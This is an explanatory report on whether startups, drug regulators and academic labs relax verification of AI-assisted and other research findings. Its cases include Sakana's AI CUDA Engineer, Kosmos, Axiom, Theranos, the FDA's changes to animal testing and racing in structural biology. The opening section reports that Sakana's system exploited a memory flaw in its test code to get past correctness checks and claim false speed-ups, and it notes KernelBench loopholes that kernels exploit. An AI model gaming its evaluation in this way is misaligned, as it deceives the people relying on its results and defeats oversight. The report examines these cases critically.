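On 20 February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI released a system that writes CUDA kernels, small programs that run operations such as matrix multiplication on Nvidia's graphics chips. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presented the system as the first comprehensive framework for discovering kernels fully automatically. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quoted the company's claim of "speedups as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch,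 a standard software library for machine learning.

Language models proposed kernels, and test code compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's and timed it. This kind of search favours any program that gets past the test code quickly, whether or not it does the required computation. Within two days, an X user called main_horse had run some of the published kernels and found that the system was cheating. In a correction dated 22 February, which Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces, Sakana said the system had found a memory exploit in the test code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana apologised, tightened its tests and promised a revised paper. Its chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the real speed gain would be closer to 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

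In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues published a fuller account, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a newer version of the system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the usual benchmark for AI-written kernels. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times once they excluded the tasks with loopholes. Some kernels had fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. In some tasks, the correct outputs are so close to zero that a kernel can skip most of the calculation and still land within the permitted error. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had already flagged about 40 of the benchmark's 250 tasks as problematic.

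Sakana tested its kernels before publishing them. Verification requires an independent test, and this one failed because the system could interfere with it. A hundredfold gain over a library that specialists had tuned for years should have prompted someone at the company to read the fastest kernels by hand. That check would have taken little time, since an outsider did something similar in two days.

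The error came out quickly because Sakana had published the code. If Sakana had kept the kernels private, it could have kept quoting the hundredfold figure to investors until a customer tried one. But later users still have to do some of the checking. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, a paper of March 2026, compares its own kernels with Sakana's archive of about 30,000. For each of 59 problems, the researchers took the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct and screened it for cheating, moving on to the next fastest if it failed.

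### What a buyer of Kosmos would have to check

Edison Scientific, a San Francisco company, measured and published how often its product, Kosmos, was wrong. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research question, and it works for up to 12 hours. In an average run it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. It then writes a report that links every statement to the code or paper it came from.

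Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, had scientists grade 102 statements from three reports. The graders did not see Kosmos's code or citations. They had to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. The paper gives the results as percentages, which imply these counts:

| Type of statement | Graded | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 (85.5%) |
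| Literature | 28 | 23 (82.1%) |
| Interpretation | 19 | 11 (57.9%) |
| All | 102 | 81 (79.4%) |

Edison picked the three reports as representative. With only 19 interpretations, the true accuracy for interpretation could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Still, a lower figure for interpretation fits the graders' observation that Kosmos's claims tended to be too strong. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

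A typical report describes three or four discoveries, each involving about 25 claims. At 79% accuracy, about five claims per discovery would be wrong, and the buyer would not know which ones.

A buyer could realistically check the data analysis. Each discovery draws on eight or nine pieces of work by Kosmos's agents, and Mitchener and colleagues assume that an expert needs two hours for one analysis, so redoing them all would take up to 18 hours per discovery. Scientists who worked with Edison estimated that a full run replaced about six months of their own research, so a buyer who redid every analysis would still save most of that time. To check a claim about the literature, the buyer would have to see whether the cited papers support it.

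Interpretation is harder to check, and it is probably what most buyers are paying for. In one test, Kosmos analysed data on the brain chemistry of mice whose body temperature researchers had lowered. For the 15 substances that changed most, its figures matched the original study's almost perfectly (R² = 0.998). Kosmos also concluded that the cooled brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, rather than making new ones. The data could not establish this, because they showed how much of each substance was present at one moment, not how fast it was being made. A buyer who reran the code would have got the same numbers, but testing the conclusion would have required a new experiment with measurements over time.

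Running Kosmos a second time would be a weak check on its results. Kosmos does not always make the same discoveries twice, and its direction depends on how the user phrases the question, so a result that disappears on the second run is suspect. But a result may reappear only because both runs made the same mistake.

Edison has been open about its error rate but leaves most of the checking to its customers. Mitchener and colleagues write that no automated method can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, novel and significant, and they call human oversight crucial. Whether anyone acts on an unchecked finding from Kosmos depends on how much checking Edison's customers do.

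### Axiom and the startups that sell verification

Carina Hong left a doctorate in mathematics at Stanford and founded Axiom Math in March 2025. Its system, AxiomProver, translates a problem into Lean and produces a machine-checked proof. Human mathematicians then write a conventional paper to accompany it. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* reported the company's statement that five leading journals had accepted such papers. Referees can judge whether a result is new and who deserves credit for it, which Lean cannot do.

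Investors have rewarded this approach. Axiom raised $200 million in March 2026 at a valuation of $1.6 billion. Harmonic, a rival, had reached $1.45 billion in January. Harmonic's chief executive, Tudor Achim, promised "no hallucinations" in the quantitative fields its system covers, according to The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content* (2025). Pressure to impress investors can therefore lead a startup to check more, if the investors think they are paying for checking.

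Customers can rerun a Lean check themselves, so they have a reason to pay more for a careful supplier. Axiom also needs an advantage over OpenAI, which has far more money and whose general-purpose models solve research problems too. Axiom would lose that advantage if it sold a "verified" theorem that turned out to be false. In the rule for when skipping a check is worthwhile, Axiom's loss from an error is close to the value of the whole company, while the computer's check costs relatively little.

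Edison's customers, by contrast, cannot tell at a glance whether it has checked an interpretation thoroughly, and checking each one properly might take a laboratory months. A competitor that skipped this work could sell a similar-looking report at a lower price. A startup in this position therefore has a reason to leave the checking to its customers.

Even a company that sells verification may not verify everything its results depend on. Nine days after Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Axiom extended the method to two large classes of number systems, publishing a 73-page paper and about 1.33 million lines of Lean code. Inc. Russia reported that the proofs rely on three previously published theorems, which Axiom had entered as axioms. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so its check establishes the results only if the three theorems are true and Axiom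 transcribed them correctly. Mathematicians routinely rely on each other's theorems, and anyone can find these three assumptions in the published code. But nobody outside the company had fully checked the work when Axiom announced it.

Axiom is also doing slower work that should reduce the need for such shortcuts. According to Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, the company announced in November a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebraic geometry and related fields. Lean users had formalized little of that subject before. If the translation is faithful, later proofs can build on the Stacks Project's results instead of assuming them.

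### Materials and biology

Discovered Materials, a San Francisco startup that looks for new substances for advanced chips, has tried to create something similar in a field with no equivalent of Lean. It offered $1 million in prizes for solutions to five open problems and recruited academics to specify them. Because the company set the problems before anyone had answers, nobody can choose the test to suit a result. Fernholz reported in *A YC startup is putting $1M behind 5 unsolved materials science problems* that the company first let leading AI models work on each problem for several days, and they made little progress.

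Discovered Materials also works with large chip makers on research projects. A chip maker would almost certainly test a new material before building a production line around it, so the company has little to gain from overstating a result.

In biology it can take years to find out whether a claim is right, and investors may react long before then. The clearest case of 2026 comes from Anthropic, which is too big to count as a startup. In September it used 950 AI agents to search a database of DNA sequences for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. After 21 hours the agents had picked out 3,500 enzymes, which the company narrowed to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company suspected it "could represent a new gene editing mechanism".

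No journal had reviewed Anthropic's discovery of a CRISPR-like system, and nobody had established what the system does. Shares in gene-editing companies still fell shortly after the announcement, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years. The team had shared key findings with Claude while using it for their work, and he worried that Anthropic had trained later models on them. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic denied training Claude on user transcripts and said its biologists had no access to them. The dispute is about credit for the discovery. If Mestre did find the same pattern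 independently, the pattern is more likely to be real, but that is little evidence about whether the system can edit genes.

Amodei's wording was cautious, and the finding may prove important. But a small biotechnology company could announce a pattern at this stage, attract investors with talk of gene editing, and spend the money before anyone knew whether the mechanism worked.

### Theranos and investors who could not check

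Theranos is the best-known example of a startup that raised large sums on claims that outsiders had not checked. It said it could run hundreds of tests on a drop of blood, and its valuation reached $9 billion. The case shows that investors can go a long time without noticing that a startup's claims are false. But Theranos did not sell AI-made findings, and US authorities accused it of deliberate fraud, so we can't use it to estimate how often honest startups relax verification.

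For *Stealth research*, Ioannidis (2015) searched PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, on 5 January 2015 and found only two articles by Theranos employees, neither related to the company's technology. According to The Stanford Daily, the company's lawyers tried to persuade him to soften his criticism, arguing that Theranos was obtaining approval from the US drug regulator. Public doubts about the accuracy of Theranos's tests began with a Wall Street Journal investigation that October.

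The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2018) alleged that Theranos and its two leading executives raised more than $700 million from late 2013 to 2015 while deceiving investors, partly through misleading demonstrations of the technology. Elizabeth Holmes, the founder, settled without admitting or denying the charges. According to the SEC, she agreed to pay $500,000, give up her voting control and 18.9 million shares, and stay out of the leadership of public companies for ten years.

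The investors could have asked for published evidence, but most could not have judged the technology themselves. Ioannidis said in MedCity News' *Health unicorns’ valuations often outweigh their body of peer-reviewed research, study finds* (2019) that biomedicine is so specialised that even investors with medical degrees or doctorates may not understand a startup's science. As a journal editor, he usually depends on specialists to review papers.

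Cristea, Cahan and Ioannidis (2019), in a second paper called *Stealth research*, examined 47 health unicorns (startups that had reached valuations of at least $1 billion) to see whether Theranos was an exception. Eighteen were still private startups, and 29 had exited, usually by going public or being bought. The researchers searched PubMed for papers that the companies had helped to write and counted a paper as highly cited if it had at least 50 citations. Ioannidis told MedCity News (2019) that this threshold was arbitrary.

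| | Current unicorns (18) | Exited unicorns (29) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers found | 425 | 413 |
| Highly cited papers | 34 (8%) | 47 (11%) |
| Companies with no highly cited paper | 10 | 12 |

23andMe and Adaptive Biotechnologies wrote 196 of the 425 papers from current digital health unicorns, MedTech Dive reported. Three other unicorns had published nothing. *Most digital health unicorns lack peer-reviewed research data*, by Muoio, reports that researchers found no significant correlation between a company's valuation and its publications.

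Racquel Bracken, an investor at Venrock Capital, objected that the sample was largely technology companies rather than biological ones. Cahan replied that fewer than a third were digital health companies. Nina Kjellson, an investor at Canaan Partners, also objected, arguing that publications are only a small part of what makes private research rigorous.

Both have a point. Oscar Health, one of the three companies with no papers, is a health insurer, so it has less reason to publish in biomedical journals than a company with a new blood test. Citations also take years to accumulate, which puts young companies at a disadvantage. But private scrutiny can fail even when the buyer is an expert. AstraZeneca paid more than $7 billion for Acerta Pharma, one of the companies in the study, and it later emerged that Acerta had fabricated preclinical data for its main leukaemia drug.

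The study found no correlation between publishing and valuation, but every company in its sample had already reached $1 billion. It therefore cannot show whether publishing helped them get there, or how many startups failed because they had no evidence to show. *Voice is the New Blood*, a 2025 analysis of health startups' websites, overstates the finding by citing it as evidence that publishing does not affect a company's valuation "in any way". The study does establish that a health startup can reach $1 billion with hardly any peer-reviewed research.

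### Which startups would relax first

The startup in the earlier example had $20 million to lose, and waiting for a check cost it $4 million. If it instead had enough cash for 18 months and the check took two years, waiting would destroy the company. An error could do no worse, so under the rule it should skip the check however likely the finding is to be wrong. Founders risk prosecution if they know that a claim is false, but they face much less legal danger if they merely hope it is true.

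Investors can pay for a slow check. If they give a startup three years of cash on condition that it runs a two-year trial, waiting for the result no longer threatens its survival. A startup is therefore most likely to skip a slow check when its investors will provide more money based only on the announcement of a discovery.

How soon customers discover errors also matters. A startup that expects customers to find a mistake before its next funding round has good reason to check, because investors will know about the mistake when they decide whether to invest. If errors take longer to surface, the startup can raise the money first. Outsiders took two days to catch Sakana's error, but Theranos raised money for well over a year before anyone publicly doubted its tests.

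On this reasoning, the first startups to relax their checks would be those that sell biological interpretations, such as a supposed cause of a disease or a new drug target, and that depend on investors' money rather than sales. An AI system can produce such findings overnight, but the experiments that could settle whether they are true take years. Companies like Discovered Materials would probably keep checking longer if their customers test a product before paying for it. Axiom and Harmonic would probably be among the last to relax, at least for claims they advertise as verified.

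It would be hard for outsiders to see a startup relaxing its checks. They could correct Sakana because it had released its kernels, and they know Edison's error rate because the company published it. A biology startup that shows its results only to investors under a confidentiality agreement gives nobody else a chance to find mistakes. Published cases therefore probably understate how much startups have already relaxed their checks.

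## Drug companies and the US drug regulator

A biology startup can raise money on a drug target that nobody has tested, but no company may sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The FDA also decides what evidence a company must supply before it first gives a drug to people. Drug companies can therefore relax only the early checks without the FDA. Since April 2025, the agency has been revising one of the later checks, the animal tests that precede human trials.

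### Which checks a company may skip

A drug project usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body whose activity seems to drive a disease. Chemists then look for a compound that acts on it. AI systems can now help find both the target and the compound. Before any human trial, the company must give the FDA data on how the compound works and how toxic it is (dpa-AFX, *FDA Releases Draft Guidance On Alternatives To Animal Testing In Drug Development*, 2026). Phase 1 trials mainly test safety, often in healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials look for signs of benefit in patients, and phase 3 trials are meant to be large and long enough to show whether the drug works.

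Insilico Medicine (2026), a biotechnology company listed in Hong Kong, describes its drug rentosertib as the first from generative AI to enter phase 3. The drug is intended to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes the early steps of its development, and the company's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) sets out the phase 3 plan.

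| Step | What happened with rentosertib | Who decides how much checking is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | AI picked a protein called TNIK | The company |
| Design and screening of compounds | AI generated the molecule; target to candidate took about 18 months | The company |
| Laboratory and animal tests | It acted against fibrosis in several organs | The regulator |
| Phase 1 | 78 healthy volunteers, plus a separate trial in China | The regulator |
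| Phase 2a | 71 patients for 12 weeks | The regulator |
| Phase 3 | 320 patients planned, for 52 weeks | The regulator |

If Insilico had trusted its AI's choice of target without a confirming experiment, it would mostly have risked its own money, since a drug aimed at the wrong target tends to fail in trials the company pays for. Its revenue was about $106 million in the first half of 2026, largely from deals with bigger companies such as Eli Lilly and Takeda. These buyers would gain little from an unchecked finding, because they could not sell the drug until someone had completed the trials.

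AI has mainly shortened the steps that companies control. In *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico's researchers report an average of 13 months from starting a project to choosing a candidate, against an industry average of two and a half to four years. The physician leading the phase 3 trial expects final approval three to four years after it starts, if all goes well. As design gets faster, the required checks take up a larger share of the total time, and companies have more reason to ask regulators to shorten them.

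### What the rentosertib trial found

In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned the 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting the drug. The trial mainly tested safety, so its primary measure was the share of patients with at least one adverse event.

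| Group | Patients | Patients with an adverse event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 13 (72%) |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 15 (83%) |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 15 (83%) |
| Placebo | 17 | 12 (71%) |

Serious reactions to the treatment were uncommon. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the side effects that most often led patients to stop taking the drug.

The encouraging result was in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 60 mg group (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group (−116.1 to 75.6). The difference is about 119 ml, with a 95% range of about −10 to +250 ml by a rough calculation from the two published intervals, so the data are just compatible with no benefit. The 60 mg group also had the best result of the three treatment groups, which makes a lucky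 result somewhat more likely. Quality-of-life data were "largely inconclusive", according to AJMC's *AI-derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial*.

The phase 3 trial should give a much clearer answer. It will measure how fast patients lose lung capacity over a year, at 47 centres in China, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. The first patient received a dose in September 2026, so the result will not come soon.

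Rentosertib alone cannot show how often AI-designed drugs fail. Measuring that would require counting every AI-designed drug that has entered trials, including those that companies dropped, and companies have more reason to announce a first dose than a cancellation. Insilico's researchers wrote in 2025 that no drug from AI-powered discovery had yet made it through clinical testing. This record gives no reason to shorten human trials for AI-designed drugs.

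### What the FDA has changed

In April 2025 the FDA announced that it would reduce, refine or potentially replace its animal testing requirement. The proposed methods included "AI-based computational models of toxicity", according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, along with tests on human cells and on organoids, small clumps of lab-grown tissue. The agency calls these "new approach methodologies". It also planned to use safety data from countries where people had already taken a drug.

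The FDA's *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies* starts with monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made proteins that bind to a chosen target. Before the roadmap, companies had to give such a drug to animals repeatedly, often for one to six months. The Scientist's *Is This the End of Animal Testing?* reported that the roadmap's longer-term aim was to make animal studies the exception within three to five years.

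| Date | FDA action | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2025 | Monkey tests of single-target antibodies cut from six months to three, or to none | Draft guidance |
| 8 December 2025 | Approval of an AI tool for scoring liver biopsies in human trials | In force |
| 18 March 2026 | General principles for judging alternatives to animal tests | Draft guidance |
| 18 March 2026 | More freedom to replace horseshoe crab blood in tests for bacterial toxins | Updated guidance |
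| 29 May 2026 | Fewer animal tests for certain cancer drugs, for example one species instead of two | Draft guidance |
| 21 September 2026 | "Animal tests" becomes "nonclinical tests" throughout the drug regulations | Rule due to take effect on 4 February 2027 |

The September rule has the most legal force but changes the least. It removes wording that could suggest that only animal tests are acceptable. The FDA said the rule does not change evidentiary standards or prohibit animal studies (FDA, 2026). The agency will withdraw the rule if it receives significant objections, according to National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026).

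AI has played a small part so far. The biopsy tool, AIM-NASH, helps pathologists grade liver disease in patients who are already in a trial, so it replaces no animal test. The FDA reviewed 15 years of alternatives to animal tests that companies had sent to its drug centre and found that 49% were computer-based. But that category covers every kind of computer model, and most of the period predates today's AI systems.

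The FDA marked its goal of reducing six-month primate tests as "achieved" in its one-year progress report, *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026), although the change it cited was still a draft. The agency also expected to spare hundreds of primates a year, but it had not yet built a system for tracking how many animals companies use.

### The case that the FDA is relaxing verification

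The strongest evidence comes from FDA officials. In March 2026, one of them told reporters that an alternative to animal testing needs "neither validation nor qualification" before a company uses it to support a drug application, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA, NIH pledge more flexibility and $150M investment for animal testing alternatives*. Without validation, which means showing that a method is accurate and reliable for its purpose, nobody knows how many dangerous drugs the method would miss.

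Cara Kingan of the Cure Coalition wants laboratories to run new methods alongside animal tests until the new methods consistently reproduce known results. Foster's *Why animal models still matter in drug development* quotes her complaining of a "political push to fast-track the process" and saying that the FDA itself had put full validation five to ten years away.

Some kinds of harm also have no validated substitute test yet. These include, according to the FDA, damage to a developing fetus and harm from long-term use. In its September rule, the agency acknowledged that animal studies may remain important where toxicity arises from interactions between organs, which a dish of liver cells cannot reproduce.

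AI models of toxicity may also not be independent of the AI that designed the drug. Insilico already uses its own AI to choose targets, design molecules and predict how its trials will turn out. If a company also used AI trained on much the same data to predict whether its molecule was toxic, the second system could miss the same problems as the first, as Catalini and colleagues warn about AI checkers in general. Monkeys are poor models of humans in some respects, but the errors in monkey tests don't depend on what the software learned.

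### The case that the FDA is replacing a poor test

Animal tests can miss dangers. In 2006, six healthy volunteers in a phase 1 trial received TGN1412, an antibody meant for autoimmune diseases and leukaemia. Monkeys had tolerated doses up to 500 times the planned human dose. Within minutes, all six volunteers had a massive immune reaction that caused multiple organ failure. The antibody acts on a protein that works differently in monkeys, so even a perfect monkey study would have missed the danger.

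The FDA says that laboratory tests on human blood and immune cells, developed after the disaster, can now predict such reactions. However, Vessillier and colleagues (2015), whom the FDA cites on the subject, found that tests using whole blood were poor at predicting the reaction to TGN1412. A test can use human cells and still be unreliable, so the case supports validating the new methods as much as abandoning the old one.

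The FDA's often-cited figure that more than 90% of drugs that appear safe in animals never win approval is weaker evidence against animal testing than it seems. Many of these drugs fail because they do not work, which toxicity tests are not designed to detect, and the figure leaves out the dangerous compounds that animal tests stopped. In a hypothetical set of 200 compounds, 100 are toxic to people, 90 are harmless but ineffective, and 10 are good drugs. If animal tests stop 80 of the toxic compounds and nothing else, 120 compounds go forward and 110 of them (92%) fail, even though the tests caught most of the toxic ones.

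A better argument is that animal tests never had to meet the standard that critics now demand of their replacements. When the FDA announced its March draft, it said that validated alternatives had in several cases predicted human responses better than unvalidated animal models did. The horseshoe crab change also looks like a straightforward substitution, because the available data show that the synthetic reagents perform equally well.

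The scientific case for shorter tests of antibodies is fairly good. The body breaks antibodies down as it does other proteins, without the liver processing that many conventional drugs undergo. They reach few tissues, and their toxicity mostly comes from acting on the intended target. A company that drops the longer study must also write a risk assessment that weighs all the evidence, including the shorter animal study and any tests on human cells. By the rule for skipping a check, cutting the test from six months to three reduces safety only if it lowers q, the chance of catching an error. Whether it does depends on how often a danger first appears between the fourth month and the sixth.

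If the FDA accepted an untested AI model's toxicity predictions in place of an animal study, with no other evidence, it would be relaxing verification even if the predictions turned out to be right. The agency's drafts do not go that far. Companies still have to supply safety data, and FDA reviewers decide case by case whether a method is good enough for the question. Outsiders would find it harder to notice reviewers becoming less demanding than to notice a change in the written rule.

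### Why large companies have been slow to drop animal tests

At a workshop in July 2025, Jacqueline Corrigan-Curay, then acting head of the FDA's drug centre, said the largest manufacturers include animal tests by default because the practice is established. She also said companies wrongly believed the FDA had to validate an alternative before they could use it (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA, NIH officials look to curb animal testing in drug development*).

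Habit is only part of the explanation, since the same companies have lobbied for fewer tests. *Stakeholders ask FDA to expand guidance on streamlining testing* (Craven, 2026) reports that the industry group PhRMA, the biotechnology association BIO and the drug maker Genentech asked the FDA to extend the antibody guidance to more complex antibodies. Genentech also worried that the FDA might accept a short study for a first trial and later judge it insufficient for a longer one. Genentech would then have to run the six-month study anyway, or the FDA would halt its trial.

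The March draft did not settle such doubts. Eglovitch (2026), in *Industry says FDA’s guidance on animal testing alternatives needs work*, found that industry groups broadly supported it, but some complained that it was contradictory. Genentech pointed out that the draft says a test "does not necessarily need to be validated" and later calls validation critical. Amgen asked for concrete examples and a clearer account of when an alternative could be used on its own. An official told Fierce Biotech that there were no plans to offer companies faster reviews or other incentives for submitting unfamiliar methods.

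Other countries' regulators give companies another reason to keep the old tests. A company that wants to sell a drug worldwide must satisfy the strictest regulator, and the FDA concedes that this limits what its own guidance can achieve. This was already a problem in 2017, when Merck and PhRMA wanted the FDA to delay new guidance on reproductive toxicity tests for cancer drugs until an international body had finished its own (Brennan, 2017, *Merck and PhRMA to FDA*).

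A hypothetical example shows how strong this reason can be. Suppose that dropping a long animal study saves three months, but that a later demand for it would add a nine-month delay. Leaving aside the price of the study, dropping it is worthwhile only if the chance of such a demand is below one in three. If each of four regulators independently has a 10% chance of demanding it, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, just above that threshold. This is the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the most cautious regulator sets the amount of checking for everyone.

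The savings are also small for a drug company. According to the FDA, a typical antibody program uses 144 primates at up to $50,000 each, or up to $7.2 million, and costs $650 million to $750 million in total. Using no primates would therefore cut the total by only about 1%, although the time saved could be worth more.

Liability may also deter companies from dropping tests. A patient injured by a drug could ask in court why the manufacturer had dropped a test that its rivals still ran, and an insurer might ask the same before selling cover. But the company objections that Craven and Eglovitch report are about regulators, not lawsuits or insurance.

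Small companies may not change faster than large ones. They gain more from saving time and money, but a company that replaces an animal study has to pay for the alternative and for evidence that it works. Yiting Lei of the Chinese University of Hong Kong and colleagues argue that small biotechnology companies may struggle to meet these initial costs (cited in Craven, 2026, *Experts say FDA’s plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success*). A large company can spread these costs over many drugs.

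The first uses are likely to be modest. Kevin Snyder of Certara, which sells drug-modelling software, expects companies to begin with drugs that have harmed animals but that they doubt would harm people. A test on human cells could support their argument. Steven Bulera of Charles River Laboratories, which runs animal studies for drug makers, agreed in BioSpace's *FDA Blueprint Aims To Cut Regulatory Risk for Alternatives to Animal Testing* that companies may at first use the new methods to interpret animal tests rather than replace them. Both men's employers have a commercial interest in how the new methods are used. The predicted use is also worrying because companies have an obvious motive to explain away bad results.

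The number of companies that have dropped a test is unknown. Corrigan-Curay's remark predates all the draft guidance, and the industry's comments cover what companies want from the FDA rather than what they do in their laboratories. So far the large companies have behaved more like lobbyists for a new common rule than like companies breaking the current one on their own. Vaccine makers similarly committed to the FDA's standards in 2020 by pledging to complete large trials first.

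Regulators from the European Union, Germany, Japan and Australia attended the July 2025 workshop, and the FDA hopes to bring their requirements into line with its own. If they all accepted the shorter antibody tests, companies would lose their main stated reason for running the longer ones. Most companies would probably then stop running them at about the same time, without any having to go first.

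## University laboratories and the journals that check them

Drug companies need a regulator's approval before they can sell a medicine, but a university laboratory can publish whatever a journal or preprint server will accept. The laboratory decides how much to check before it submits a paper, and the journal then asks other scientists, usually unpaid, to review it. Waiting costs the laboratory little money, but a rival may publish first and take most of the credit.

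### How racing lowers the quality of research

Economists have measured the effect of such races in structural biology, which studies the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, begin with a model of two scientists who work on the same problem without seeing each other's progress. Each chooses how long to spend on it, m, to maximise

P × Q(m) × e^(−rm) × [π·θ₁ + (1 − π)·θ₂]

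P is the project's potential, the acclaim a perfect solution would bring. Q(m) is the share of that potential the scientist achieves in time m, and e^(−rm) discounts later rewards. The bracket is the scientist's expected credit, where finishing first has probability π and earns θ₁, and finishing second earns a smaller amount, θ₂. Taking more time raises quality but lowers the chance of finishing first.

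Scientists also invest more in starting high-potential projects, so anyone working on one is more likely to have a rival and has more reason to hurry. The model therefore predicts that scientists do their worst work on the questions they consider most important.

Hill and Stein tested this with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. To solve a structure by X-ray crystallography, a scientist grows crystals of the protein, fires X-rays at them and fits a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. Better crystals and a more careful fit both take time. The sample contained the first deposited structure of each of 20,434 proteins, up to 2018, so the results predate AI systems that write papers. Hill and Stein needed three measures:

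- **Potential** was the number of citations a structure's paper could expect, as a percentile. They predicted it from facts that scientists knew beforehand, such as the organism and how many papers already discussed the protein.
- **Competition** was whether a race took place. They counted a race if the losing team had already deposited its own structure when the winner's became public.
- **Quality** was an index of three scores that the archive calculates or validates itself: the fineness of detail in the X-ray data, the model's fit to data the scientist had set aside, and the share of implausible angles in the protein's backbone.

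They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. Scientists raced to finish the structures of about 10% of the high-potential proteins and 6% of the low-potential ones. The high-potential structures were finished about two and a half months sooner and scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality.

The effect on quality shrank by only 10% when Hill and Stein controlled for protein size, in case important proteins are harder to solve. Size predicts difficulty fairly well. The effect also persisted when they compared different proteins from the same senior scientist, although it was about a quarter weaker and the difference in time was no longer statistically significant.

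### Scientists with less reason to race

Structural-genomics groups provide a better test. These publicly funded teams set out to map as many kinds of protein structure as possible and rarely wrote papers about the structures, so they had less to lose if somebody else published first. The last two rows of the table, derived from Hill and Stein's published coefficients, compare high-potential with low-potential proteins.

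| | University and industry laboratories | Structural-genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Structures in the sample | 16,215 | 4,219 |
| Share with a journal paper | 83% | 19% |
| Share in a race | 8% | 3% |
| Time spent on high-potential proteins | 2½ months less | almost 2 months more |
| Quality of high-potential structures | about 0.65 standard deviations lower | about 0.26 lower |

Quality fell two and a half times as steeply in the laboratories that competed to publish as in the other groups, whereas difficulty alone should have affected both about equally. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, about 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. On low-potential proteins, where there was little reason to race, the two kinds of group did equally good work.

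The structural-genomics groups still did somewhat worse on high-potential proteins. They may have competed a little themselves, in which case 0.4 understates the effect of racing, or those proteins may have been harder for reasons other than size. The groups also deposited structures more than a year sooner on average than the other laboratories, largely because they seldom wrote a paper first.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. Some read that a rival was almost certainly working on a very similar project, and others that they almost certainly had no rival. Those with a rival planned to submit a paper after 11 months, and those without one after 17. Yet the group with a rival scored only 3.4% lower on an index of planned checks. The drop was 5% to 10% for the most important checks, which were replicating key experiments and running additional ones.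 A larger survey, with 8,237 responses from several fields, gave similar results in most of them, which suggests that scientists in a race reduce their checks but don't abandon them. However, only about one in ten of the scientists contacted replied to each survey, and people may describe themselves as more careful than they are.

They may also overestimate how much competition they face. Respondents put the chance of a rival at 57% for a modest project and 72% for an important one, but only 8% of structures from the competing laboratories were in a race. These figures are not fully comparable, because Hill and Stein could detect a race only if both teams finished. Still, a laboratory that rushes to beat an imaginary rival is in the same position as OpenAI was when it heard the false rumour about Anthropic.

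Other scientists pay for most of the damage. By one published standard, about 35% of the competing laboratories' structures were not detailed enough for drug design. Later teams recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality, but they usually had to grow new crystals and start again. Hill and Stein estimate that such repairs, at $120,000 per structure, have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. This makes b low in the rule for skipping a check, because the first team keeps the credit for a structure that others pay to improve.

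AI could make racing worse or better. If it lets more laboratories start on the same problem, each is more likely to have a rival, and the model predicts more rushing. But AI may also shorten careful work, so a laboratory would risk less by taking care. The data end in 2018, so they can't show which effect is larger.

### The A-Lab's 41 new compounds

In November 2023 a group at Berkeley reported in *Nature* that its robot laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. The group chose the 58 using data on which compounds should be stable. According to the paper's abstract on QxMD, the data came from the Materials Project, a public database of known and predicted materials, and from Google DeepMind.

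DeepMind had recently predicted up to 2.2 million new stable crystals. At the A-Lab's pace, one robot laboratory would need about 1,800 years to try to make them all.

The A-Lab automated the checking as well as the chemistry. Robots mixed and heated powders, then measured how the product scattered X-rays. The scattering pattern has peaks that depend on how the atoms are arranged. Software compared this pattern with the one expected from the intended compound and adjusted its model of the compound to improve the fit, a procedure known as Rietveld refinement. If the software classified the attempt as a failure, the system changed the recipe and tried again.

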